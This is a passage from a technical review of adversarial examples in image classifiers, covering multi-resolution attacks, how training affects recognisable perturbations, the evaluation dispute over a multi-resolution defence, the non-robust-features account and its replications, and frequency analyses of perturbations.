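Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, constrained the image without using any smoothness penalty. They wrote the perturbation as a sum of layers at different resolutions,

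$$\delta = \sum_r U_r P_r,$$

where $P_r$ is an image of $r$ by $r$ pixels and $U_r$ enlarges it to full size. For an image 224 pixels wide, $r$ runs from 1 to 224. The attack updates all the layers together by gradient steps.

The full-resolution layer could produce any perturbation by itself, so the sum doesn't rule anything out. It changes which patterns grow fastest. From a blank start, one gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the perturbation by

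$$\eta \sum_r U_r U_r^\top g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the score the attacker wants to raise. Consider the layer with $r = 56$, and suppose for simplicity that enlarging just copies each value into a block of 4 by 4 pixels. If the gradient is 0.1 at all 16 pixels, the block's value has a gradient of 1.6, so this layer moves every pixel in the block by $1.6\eta$. The full-resolution layer adds only $0.1\eta$. If half the gradients are $+0.1$ and half are $-0.1$, they cancel in the coarse layer, and only the full-resolution layer moves.

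Coarse patterns therefore develop much earlier in the search than fine ones. The smoothness comes from the path the search takes, as it does with the invertible filter in *Smooth Adversarial Examples*.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the method on seven standard ImageNet classifiers at once, with random noise and small shifts at each step. The resulting images looked like their target classes, and GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced correctly described all eight they were shown. So standard models respond to recognisable class content, even though ordinary attacks on them produce what looks like noise. But these were whole images with no norm budget, so they don't show that a perturbation of 8 levels would be recognisable.

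They also added the ingredients one at a time in an attack on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. The target caption described the University of Cambridge. Optimising pixels alone gave noise. Adding random pixel noise during the search gave a hint of structure, and adding random shifts gave recognisable buildings. They added the other resolutions last, which made the image much clearer.

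The first recognisable buildings didn't depend on the multi-resolution sum. But random shifts also have a smoothing effect, because averaging a gradient over shifts is similar to blurring it. The experiment had no run with all the resolutions but without noise and shifts, and it illustrates the comparison with a single caption.

In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) developed this into an image generator that needs no generative training. They used 100 gradient steps, three CLIP models and shifts of up to 56 pixels. In their ablation, shifts, noise and several models together produced some structure, but a coherent picture also required the multi-resolution sum. They report that shifts and noise were also crucial and no single ingredient was enough.

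The power of Fort and Whitaker's images falls with frequency $f$ roughly as $1/f^2$, as it does in photographs. This doesn't show that the images have recognisable content, since filtered noise with the same spectrum looks like clouds. They also remark that some CLIP models were particularly bad at generating images, for no obvious reason. This is stronger evidence that the model matters, because the prior was the same and so can't have produced the pictures alone. The images also tended to contain the caption's words, so a high score can come from legible text instead of the object. Fort and Whitaker discouraged this by adding a second caption with negative weight.

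Other researchers now use the technique to study models. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses it because images from unconstrained pixel optimisation can depend on quirks of one model and transfer poorly to others.

### Changing how the model was trained

Recognisable perturbations can also appear with no prior on the image. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 in several ways, each with the same random seed. They started from random noise and took 2,048 PGD steps of 2 levels towards each class, without a norm budget or a smoothness penalty. Any difference between the results must come from the model.

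| Training | Robustness to PGD | Appearance of the perturbed noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Falls quickly to zero | Mostly unrecognisable; a few identifiable to someone who knows the target |
| Defensive distillation | Falls quickly to zero | Some patterns, still not enough to identify most classes |
| Penalty on the loss gradient | Intermediate | Recognisable parts, such as tyres and antlers |
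| Penalty on the gradients of all class scores | Intermediate | Similar parts, but scattered |
| Adversarial training with single-step attacks or PGD | High | The most recognisable, including a dog, a deer and a truck |
| TRADES, normal weight | Highest | Less recognisable than with PGD training |
| TRADES, extreme weight | Perfect, but always answers "ship" | Unrecognisable |

Defensive distillation trains one network on the softened predictions of another. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises any change in the model's output when the image changes slightly. The penalty's weight sets its importance relative to accuracy.

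Helland and VanHoudnos explain the pattern with a first-order calculation. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the worst small perturbation raises the loss by about

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \delta^\top \nabla_x L = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1,$$

so adversarial training approximately adds a penalty on the gradient to the ordinary loss. The ordinary loss places the boundaries between classes, and the penalty makes the model's output change slowly as the image changes. They conclude that the combination is sufficient for recognisable perturbations. The "ship" classifier supports the need for both parts, because it has the second without the first.

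The smoothness they describe is a property of the model's response. The penalty contains no term for differences between neighbouring pixels, so a model whose output changes slowly could still have a gradient that looks like a checkerboard.

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, offer a possible link between the two kinds of smoothness. After adversarial training, the average TV of the network's filters fell from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet. Smoother filters pass on less pixel-level noise. The trained models also relied more on shape. On images such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, they went by the outline in about 67 per cent of the images they got right, compared with 25 per cent for standard models. But smoother filters are not the whole explanation, because the average filter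 TV rose slightly, from 18.4 to 20.0, in ResNet-50, which had the strongest preference for shape.

Perturbations towards the horse class often included a rider, and Helland and VanHoudnos estimate that about 20 per cent of the horse photographs in the training set have one. This suggests that the network learned the recognisable content from the data, since there was no image prior to supply riders. Helland and VanHoudnos describe the observation as anecdotal, and they judged all the images themselves, knowing the target classes. Asking people who didn't know the target to name each image would be a stronger test.

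### Searching inside an image generator

In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) changed the internal activations of BigGAN, a generator trained to produce realistic photographs. In their most successful version, the generator drew a square patch, which they pasted into many photographs at random positions. They adjusted the activations until a ResNet-50 classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen. The patch covered a sixteenth of the image and was plainly visible, so this is a different kind of attack from a small perturbation.

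Casper and colleagues always include a TV penalty in their objective. In one comparison, they removed the generator and optimised the patch's pixels directly, but kept the TV penalty, the random transformations and the starting image. The resulting patches had more high-frequency patterns and less coherent objects than those made with the generator, and were the least effective of the seven versions at fooling the classifier. TV at that weight was not enough to produce a coherent object, although Casper and colleagues judged coherence by eye and don't report trying stronger weights.

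The generator's patches are harder to interpret than they look, because a generator trained on photographs tends to draw objects regardless of what the classifier responds to. Casper and colleagues therefore tested their interpretations with real objects. Patches that made the classifier mistake bees for flies often contained coloured circles, which suggested traffic lights, so the researchers pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The classifier had labelled the original picture "bee" with 55 per cent confidence, and it labelled the altered one "fly" with 97 per cent confidence.

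This avoids the inference problem, because neither the generator nor the optimiser made the traffic light. If the classifier still makes the predicted mistake, the association is in the classifier. The evidence is only a proof of concept, as Casper and colleagues say. They tried up to ten natural patches for most of the attacks and displayed the six images out of 50 on which the pasted object worked best.

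### The dispute over a multi-resolution defence

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also built a defence from the multi-resolution idea. It makes copies of the image at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, scales them back to full size, adds random noise and shifts, and stacks them as one input. Separate classifiers then make predictions from the network's intermediate layers. A rule called CrossMax rescales their scores and takes, for example, the third highest for each class, so that one badly fooled layer can't determine the result.

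Gradient steps against this model turned a plain grey image into recognisable apples and girls. The same procedure produced noise on a standard model and only suggestive patterns on a leading adversarially trained one. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model whose adversarial perturbations usually look interpretable will also be robust. For a perturbation budget of 8 levels, they reported robust accuracy (the share of images still labelled correctly under attack) of about 72 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 48 per cent on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes.

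An outside group then reported that it had reduced the defence's robust accuracy to nearly zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) identified a bug in that attack. The attack ran up to 20 rounds of PGD, and each round limited pixel changes relative to the previous round's output instead of the original photograph. The largest pixel change was 8 levels after one round, about 16 after two and 31 after four, and it could reach 160. The group accepted the correction. With a proper limit and a stronger version of the model, Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20 per cent on CIFAR-100.

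Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) give the corrected evaluation in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (this is a different Zhang from the one behind *Smooth Adversarial Examples*). They trained the defence from its public code and improved their attack in steps.

| Attack, budget of 8 levels | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
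| AutoAttack, the standard test suite | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients also averaged over the model's random choices | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result per image from this attack and a second one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

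The large drops came from removing obstacles to the attacker's search. CrossMax and the random noise had made the gradient a poor guide to nearby adversarial examples, a problem called gradient masking.

Zhang and colleagues tested 100 images, so each figure is uncertain by several points. The claimed 72 per cent was for a combination of three models that Fort and Lakshminarayanan hadn't released, and Fort's result of more than 20 per cent was also for a stronger model than the one in the first attack. The larger versions may therefore keep some robustness. But even Fort's figure is less than half of the original 48 per cent, and the released version has very little robustness left.

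### Why recognisable perturbations don't prove robustness

The corrected attack still produced some recognisable perturbations, such as one that turned a cat into a dog. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier defence, ME-Net, that also had interpretable gradients and only modest robustness.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Take a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images whose 3,072 weights form a perfect picture of a cat. An attacker who wants the label "cat" follows the weights, so every such perturbation resembles that cat. If the weights have an average absolute size of 0.01 and pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 8 levels can change the score by

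$$\frac{8}{255} \times 3072 \times 0.01 \approx 0.96.$$

A photograph that the classifier places 0.5 from the boundary is vulnerable and one at a distance of 2 is safe, even though the picture in the weights is the same for both. The direction of the gradient determines whether a perturbation is recognisable. The classifier is robust on a photograph if no perturbation within the budget can move the score across the boundary.

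In a deep network, a recognisable perturbation also does not show that the model is robust. It is the result of one long search, whereas robustness requires that no perturbation within the budget succeeds. A model can have some recognisable adversarial directions and many unrecognisable ones, and gradient masking can hide the unrecognisable ones from a weak attack. A robust model need not have recognisable perturbations either, since a classifier that always predicts "ship" is perfectly robust and has none.

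### Do people respond to the same patterns?

Fort suggests that some successful attacks on the multi-resolution defence aren't mistakes by the model. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most people chose "road" for an image of a house and "mountain" for an image of the sea, as the model had. If a perturbation of 8 levels can change what people see, a benchmark should not count every changed label as a failure. But two selected images and a restricted list of answers are weak evidence, and the audience saw no other perturbations of the same size for comparison.

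Earlier research shows why comparisons matter. Zhou and Firestone reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people could often predict the labels machines gave to a range of conspicuous adversarial images. Dujmović and colleagues found in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement was weak, varied a lot between images, and dropped to near chance when they controlled for the choice of images and the answer options. They attributed much of the remaining agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

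In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used less conspicuous perturbations and stricter controls. In their first experiment, 38 people briefly saw an image and chose between its true class and the attack's target. Their error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the same perturbation turned upside down. But the perturbation budget was fairly large, at 32 levels, and the perturbation might simply have covered up useful parts of the photograph.

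Three further experiments, each with nearly 400 people, used budgets from 2 to 16 levels and set no time limit. Participants saw two perturbed versions of one photograph and chose the one that looked more like a named class, such as a cat.

- In one experiment, the photograph already showed the named class, and the two perturbations raised and lowered the networks' confidence in it. The bias towards the version the networks favoured was 3 to 5 percentage points.
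- In another, the photograph showed something else. One version had a perturbation towards the named class, and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right. The bias was 5 to 7 points.
- In the last, the two perturbations targeted different wrong classes, and participants had to pick the one that matched the named class. The bias was again 5 to 7 points.

The bias grew with the budget and appeared for every target class. The flipped control has the same norms and anisotropic TV as the original perturbation, so smoothness can't explain why people preferred the unflipped version. A free-standing picture hidden in the perturbation can't explain it either, since a picture of a cat still looks like a cat when mirrored. The effect seems to depend on how the perturbation fits the photograph beneath it, perhaps by strengthening or weakening shapes that are already there.

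People had to pick one of two nearly identical images, so a bias of 6 points means about 56 choices out of 100 instead of 50. They could have made those choices without seeing a cat in either image.

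## What is the non-robust feature account, and what do its experiments show?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) bases its explanation of adversarial examples on the idea that a model may be able to learn something true about the target class from a perturbation, even though people can rarely say what the perturbation depicts. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. Some of these patterns are so fragile that a small perturbation can reverse them. On this account, an attack works because it changes patterns that are useful for classifying ordinary images, and it transfers to other models because they learn much the same patterns from similar data.

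The rival view is that a perturbation exploits a flaw in one particular model, such as a response it learned by chance from limited training data. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the same group say they never meant to rule this out, and they accept that Nakkiran had built such adversarial examples. They claim that fixing these flaws wouldn't remove the vulnerability, because the useful but fragile patterns would still be in the data.

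### Useful and robustly useful features

The definitions are for a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, with mean zero and variance one over the data. It is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho.$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst perturbation from a chosen set $\Delta$:

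$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$.

Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on $\Delta$. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derives a formula for linear features that makes this easy to see. Suppose a feature measures how far an image lies along a direction of length 1, and the images have a standard deviation of $s$ along it. Under an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$, its robust usefulness is

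$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] - \frac{\varepsilon}{s}.$$

If a feature has a usefulness of 0.3 and $s = 1$, its usefulness drops to $-0.2$ when $\varepsilon = 0.5$, so it is non-robust. When $\varepsilon = 0.25$, its usefulness drops only to 0.05, so it is robust. If $s = 5$, the feature is robust at both values of $\varepsilon$.

Neither definition mentions frequency, smoothness or what people can see. In principle, a non-robust feature could be a faint tint over the whole image. However, the choice of $\Delta$ can make smoothness affect which features are robust. A feature that responds to a fine checkerboard could be non-robust under an ordinary $\ell_\infty$ budget, but it becomes robust if $\Delta$ contains only perturbations with very low total variation, because none of them can change it much.

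### The geometry of a Gaussian example

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a problem simple enough for exact mathematics. The two classes follow Gaussian distributions with means $+\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. The most accurate classifier is

$$C(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(x^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu\right).$$

When the coordinates are independent, this weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. A tiny difference between the classes therefore gets a large weight if it is reliable enough.

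Suppose the first of two coordinates has a mean of $\pm 2$ and a standard deviation of 2, and the second has a mean of $\pm 0.2$ and a standard deviation of 0.1. The classifier gives them weights of 0.5 and 20 and is right 98.7 per cent of the time on clean data. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.4 can move a typical second coordinate from one class's mean to the other's, which cuts accuracy to 9 per cent. A classifier that used only the first coordinate would be right 84 per cent of the time on clean data and 79 per cent under the same attack.

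The classifier is right to use the second coordinate, which is the better predictor. It is vulnerable because the attacker can take a step of 0.4 in any direction, and that step is four standard deviations along the second coordinate but only a fifth of one along the first. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total variance, the attack does the least damage when the data vary equally in all directions.

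They also work out what adversarial training does in a slightly relaxed version of this problem. The learner still finds the true means but overestimates the variances:

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}.$$

Here $1/\lambda$ depends on the attacker's budget (this $\lambda$ is not the smoothness weight). With $1/\lambda = 0.1$, the second coordinate's variance rises from 0.01 to 0.137 and the first's only from 4 to 4.2, so the ratio of the weights falls from 40 to about 3. Accuracy on clean data drops to 90 per cent, but accuracy under the attack is 74 per cent.

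The classifier's gradient also turns towards the line between the two class means, reducing the angle between them from 83 degrees to 66. This may partly explain Helland and VanHoudnos's finding that adversarially trained networks have more recognisable perturbations. But the theorem on gradients compares only the worst cases over all possible means, and photographs aren't Gaussian.

Robustness reduces accuracy in this example, but not always. Ilyas and colleagues give a different two-dimensional dataset where one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, yet standard training finds another that is accurate but fragile.

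### Rebuilding a training set from a model's features

If fragile patterns in the data cause the vulnerability, then removing them from the training images should make a model more robust, even with standard training. Nobody can edit these patterns directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter:

1. Take a training image $x$ with label $y$ and record the network's activations $g(x)$ in its last layer before the class scores.
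2. Pick another training image at random as a starting point.
3. Change this second image by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10, until its activations are as close as possible to $g(x)$.
4. Save the result under the label $y$.

Patterns the network ignores should stay as they were in the starting image. Since that image's class has nothing to do with $y$, these patterns shouldn't help predict $y$. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with a standard network as the filter. They then trained new networks in the standard way on each set of rebuilt images and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 2.3 levels.

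| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Under attack, budget 0.25 | Under attack, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt from the standard network | Standard | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Rebuilt from the adversarially trained network | Standard | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |

The last row shows that the training data affect robustness, since the training method is the same as in the first row. In the third row, the images rebuilt from the standard network mostly still look like their starting images, so their labels seem wrong to a person, but a network trained on them can classify ordinary photographs. Other architectures gave the same pattern, so the images don't just encode the original network's weights.

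The procedure is similar to Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversion of activations, but without the smoothness prior. Ilyas and colleagues argue that such priors hide patterns that standard models use. A total variation penalty may therefore make an explanation easier to read but less faithful to the model.

Removing the fragile patterns only partly worked. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The network trained on the robust images scored 84.5 per cent on clean photographs and 42.2 per cent under attacks with a budget of 3 levels. At 8 levels it scored 2.0 per cent, while an adversarially trained network scored 61.6 per cent. The network trained on the non-robust images scored 81.5 per cent on clean photographs.

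Crawford and colleagues then used the network trained on the robust images as the filter for another round of rebuilding. They compared the new images by eye and found them much more like the non-robust set than the robust one. From this and a separate measure of how well perturbations carry over between networks, they concluded that the network had again learned non-robust features from images meant to exclude them.

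### Training on images with the wrong labels

The best-known evidence for the account is a relabelled training test, which asks whether a model can learn a task from perturbations alone. Ilyas and colleagues ran it as follows:

1. For each training image, choose a target class.
2. Compute a small perturbation that makes a standard network predict the target. On CIFAR-10, they used 100 steps of PGD within an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.
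3. Label the perturbed image with the target class. A picture that people would still call a dog might now have the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

If the perturbations contain patterns that real cats have, the new network should recognise some real cats. It would do badly on ordinary photographs if the perturbations exploited flaws unrelated to real images, because it would have learned those flaws.

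In the first version of the dataset, $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{\text{rand}}$, each image gets a random target, so the visible object gives no information about the label. In the second, $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{\text{det}}$, the target is always the next class in a fixed order, so every cat is labeled "deer", every deer is labeled "dog", and so on.

Shifted targets make the test harder because the visible object now predicts the training label perfectly, but through a rule that is wrong on the test set. A network that learned this rule would classify every ordinary cat as a deer and score close to zero. To do well, it has to rely on the perturbation rather than the object, even though either would have been enough during training.

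On CIFAR-10, the network trained with shifted targets gave the correct label to 43.7 per cent of ordinary photographs and the shifted label to 16.2 per cent. When Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network instead, the figures were 5.8 per cent correct and 65.5 per cent shifted, which is roughly what we would expect from a network that learned from the visible objects.

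Crawford and colleagues repeated both versions in 2026. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) provides a third set of figures, from networks trained on both kinds of data for a different purpose. The ImageNet rows use nine broad classes, such as dogs and insects, made by grouping some of ImageNet's original classes.

| Study | Images | Random targets | Shifted targets |
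|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| Springer and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 46.8% | 21.9% |
| Crawford and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | ImageNet, nine groups | 87.9% | 64.4% |
| Springer and colleagues | ImageNet, nine groups, 64 pixels wide | 49.2% | 38.3% |

All these results are well above the 10 or 11 per cent expected from guessing, so the effect is real, but its size varies a lot. All three groups used a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, so the type of network can't explain the differences there. One possible cause is when each group stopped training. Ilyas and colleagues point out that images held back from the relabelled set have the same misleading labels, so they can't be used to tell when the network is doing best on ordinary photographs.

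The accuracies also don't measure how much of a normal model's performance comes from non-robust features. The attack changes each image until the standard network confidently predicts the target, so these features are probably stronger in the altered images than in ordinary ones. The test shows that a network can learn from non-robust features and may favor them, but not how much it relies on them at their natural strength.

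In the same exchange, Eric Wallace showed that networks can also learn from other kinds of mislabelled data, and suggested that the new network is simply acquiring the old network's knowledge. Engstrom and colleagues largely agree, but reply that this knowledge would not help on ordinary photographs unless the features behind it were useful there. Wallace's objection is therefore more a description of how the signal reaches the new network than an argument against the account.

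### Do robust cues leak into the test?

A small perturbation can't reverse a robust feature, but it can shift one slightly. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the new network might be learning from these slight shifts instead of non-robust features.

Engstrom and colleagues explain the problem with a feature that is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and an attack that can change it by 0.1. With random targets, half the images labelled "cat" start at $+1$ and half at $-1$, so their average is zero. The attack adds 0.1 to each, so the feature weakly predicts the label. With shifted targets, every image labelled "cat" is a dog that has moved from $-1$ to $-0.9$, so the feature still indicates "dog".

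Goh measured the leakage using the ten outputs of a robust CIFAR-10 linear classifier, one for each class, as features. Because these features are linear, he could prove that they were robust to an $\ell_2$ change of 0.25. He then trained another linear classifier on the relabelled images, using only these features. It scored 23.5 per cent on ordinary test photographs when trained with random targets, and 6.81 per cent, which is below chance, when trained with shifted targets.

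Goh gives the first result as 23.5 points out of 88, but the 88 seems to be the ImageNet figure, since the corresponding CIFAR-10 accuracy is 63.3 per cent. If we subtract 10 points for guessing from both 23.5 and 63.3, the robust features recover about a quarter of the above-chance accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is a lower bound, because a non-linear classifier might recover more.

The random-target results therefore overstate the evidence for non-robust features by an unknown amount. The shifted-target results don't have this problem, and Goh himself concludes that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in that experiment. Engstrom and colleagues say that leakage was one of their main reasons for designing the second dataset. So the shifted-target accuracy of 43.7 per cent, or 33.4 per cent in the 2026 replication, is better evidence than the larger random-target figures.

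### Two ways to construct a non-robust feature

Goh also looked for explicit examples of useful, non-robust features. None of the main directions in which CIFAR-10 pictures of frogs and trucks vary was both useful and non-robust by itself. He then built such features in two ways.

In one construction, he combined many weak features. Suppose 100 uncorrelated features each have a usefulness of 0.05 and lose 1 under attack. Their sum, rescaled to a variance of one, has a usefulness of $100 \times 0.05/\sqrt{100} = 0.5$ but still loses 1 under attack, which leaves $-0.5$. The combined feature is fairly useful and clearly non-robust, which is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

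The other construction exposes a flaw in the definition. Suppose a robust feature has a usefulness of 0.6 and loses 0.1 under attack. Mixing it equally with an uncorrelated, useless feature that loses 1 gives a feature that has a usefulness of 0.42 and loses 0.71. This mixture also counts as useful and non-robust, even though all its predictive power comes from the robust feature and the useless one causes all its fragility.

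Engstrom and colleagues accept that their definition allows a feature to mix a robust, useful part with a non-robust, useless one, but argue that the shifted-target test rules this out as an explanation of their results. The attack would reverse only the useless part. The robust part would still indicate the original class, so the new network would learn to connect it with the wrong label and fail on ordinary photographs. The networks didn't fail, so the experiment supports a stronger claim than the definition expresses. Goh found this surprising and said that finding a definition that separates the two cases was an open problem.

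### Fragile parts of visible patterns

Springer and colleagues propose that many non-robust features are small parts of patterns that people recognise, rather than something unrelated to the object, such as a trace left by a camera. For example, a dog's whole shape is hard to change with a small perturbation, but the texture of its nose is much easier to alter and may predict "dog" nearly as well.

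To test this, they trained networks on images relabelled so that mainly non-robust features could help predict the new labels. They then tested the networks on CIFAR-10 photographs rebuilt from the activations of adversarially trained networks, in which only robust features should predict the label. If the non-robust features were unrelated to the robust ones, the rebuilding should have removed the non-robust features, and accuracy should have fallen to chance.

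With random targets, accuracy on these rebuilt photographs was 21 to 23 per cent, but leakage could explain some of that. With shifted targets, it was 11 to 14 per cent, barely above the 10 per cent expected by chance. The ImageNet results are more convincing, because networks trained with shifted targets scored 22 to 24 per cent, about twice the chance level.

This could also explain why the network that Crawford and colleagues trained on robust images in their replication was still so vulnerable. If the nose texture is part of the dog, an image rebuilt to contain the dog will contain the texture too. Alternatively, the adversarially trained network may be an imperfect filter that lets unrelated patterns through. Neither experiment distinguishes between these explanations.

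Recognisable perturbations don't necessarily contain more useful information. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) ran the random-target test on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, comparing ordinary perturbations, computed separately for each image, with universal ones that work on many images. When magnified, the universal perturbations contained patches that looked like birds or cats' heads, while the ordinary ones looked like noise. But new networks trained on the ordinary perturbations reached 74.5 per cent accuracy, compared with only 23.2 per cent for those trained on the universal ones.

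When Park and colleagues computed each pattern on a few images, the result fell between these extremes, at 57.4 per cent for 8 images and 34.3 per cent for 16. Universal perturbations also transferred less well to other networks. However, a network given universal perturbations is trained on the same patterns repeatedly, so it might memorise them without learning the variety in a class. Even so, the comparison suggests that a perturbation's appearance is not a reliable guide to the information it contains.

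### Medical images

Nearly all of this evidence comes from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, extended the random-target test to five medical datasets: tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal scans, abdominal CT slices and breast ultrasound. All the images were 32 pixels wide, and the perturbations had an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4 levels. They reported balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight.

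Networks trained on the relabelled images beat chance on all five datasets. They scored 59.2 per cent on the tissue slides, where chance is 11 per cent, and 81.6 per cent on the chest X-rays, where chance is 50 per cent. Doubling the perturbation budget to 8 levels didn't change the overall pattern.

Mouton and colleagues used only random targets, so some of this accuracy may come from leakage. The chest X-rays have only two classes, normal and pneumonia. If the attack always changed the class, random targets would be the same as shifted ones, and the 81.6 per cent accuracy would be strong evidence. But the paper describes the robust features as uncorrelated with the new labels, which would require about half the images to keep their original class.

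They also compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely mostly on robust features. On clean tissue slides, the standard network scored 88.6 per cent and the adversarially trained one 76.1. On slides altered by blur, noise, changes in contrast and similar corruptions, the standard network scored 24.9 per cent and the adversarially trained one 45.8. On retinal scans, the standard network also did better on clean images, by 82.9 per cent to 72.6, and worse on corrupted ones, by 27.7 to 60.9. Adversarial training gave the best results under corruption on every dataset except the chest X-rays.

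Usefulness, like robustness, is relative, because it is defined as an average over one distribution of images. A pattern that predicts a diagnosis in clean scans may predict very little once the scans are blurred. Mouton and colleagues tested only artificial corruptions. They didn't train the standard networks to cope with these, though such training might have narrowed the gap. Scans from a different hospital would better test whether these features are useful for diagnosis beyond one dataset.

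## Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency?

People who call adversarial perturbations high-frequency may mean that ordinary attacks produce a lot of fine detail, that models use fine detail to classify images, or that models are vulnerable only through fine detail. There is good evidence that models use fine detail, and fair evidence that ordinary attacks produce it, at least on small images. But attackers can also fool models without fine detail.

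These claims have different consequences for smoothness penalties. If models were vulnerable only at high frequencies, a strong enough penalty would make every attack fail, and blurring the input would protect a model.

### The spectra of ordinary attacks

In *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020) ran four attacks, including PGD and Carlini–Wagner, on 200 CIFAR-10 images. They took the cosine transform of each image before and after the attack and divided the change in each component by the component's original value. By this measure, all four attacks mostly changed the middle and high frequencies.

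The division exaggerates changes at high frequencies, because photographs have much smaller components there. If a photograph has a low-frequency component of 100 and a high-frequency component of 1, adding 0.5 to each changes the first by 0.5 per cent and the second by 50 per cent. Random noise that is equally strong at every frequency would therefore also look high-frequency.

They also offer a proof that attackers should prefer high frequencies. If $X_k$ is the component of the image $x$ at frequency $k$, then

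$$\|x - x'\|_1 \ge |X_0 - X'_0|,$$

so a large change at frequency zero requires a large total change in pixel values. But the same bound holds at every frequency. Each Fourier wave has size 1 at every pixel, which gives

$$|X_k - X'_k| = \left|\sum_n (x_n - x'_n)\,e^{-2\pi \mathrm{i} kn/d}\right| \le \sum_n |x_n - x'_n|.$$

The inequality therefore gives an attacker no reason to prefer high frequencies over low ones.

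In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured the spectrum of PGD perturbations without this division. For a standard model, the perturbations were spread about evenly over all frequencies, which makes them much more high-frequency than photographs but no more so than random noise. An even spread still puts most of the energy into fine detail, because there are more high-frequency components than low-frequency ones. In one channel of an image 32 pixels wide, only 197 of the 1,024 components lie within 8 steps of frequency zero, so about 81 per cent of the energy lies further out.

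The perturbations for an adversarially trained model had a spectrum like that of photographs. Yin and colleagues suggest this may be why such models have recognisable gradients, since feature visualisation also favours low frequencies.

A perturbation's spectrum depends on the attack algorithm as well as the model. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) points out that the sign step in $\ell_\infty$ attacks moves low-frequency information into high frequencies. For example, if the gradient is a single smooth wave, its sign is a square wave. The original frequency then has $8/\pi^2$, or about 81 per cent, of the energy, and the rest goes to frequencies at least three times as high.

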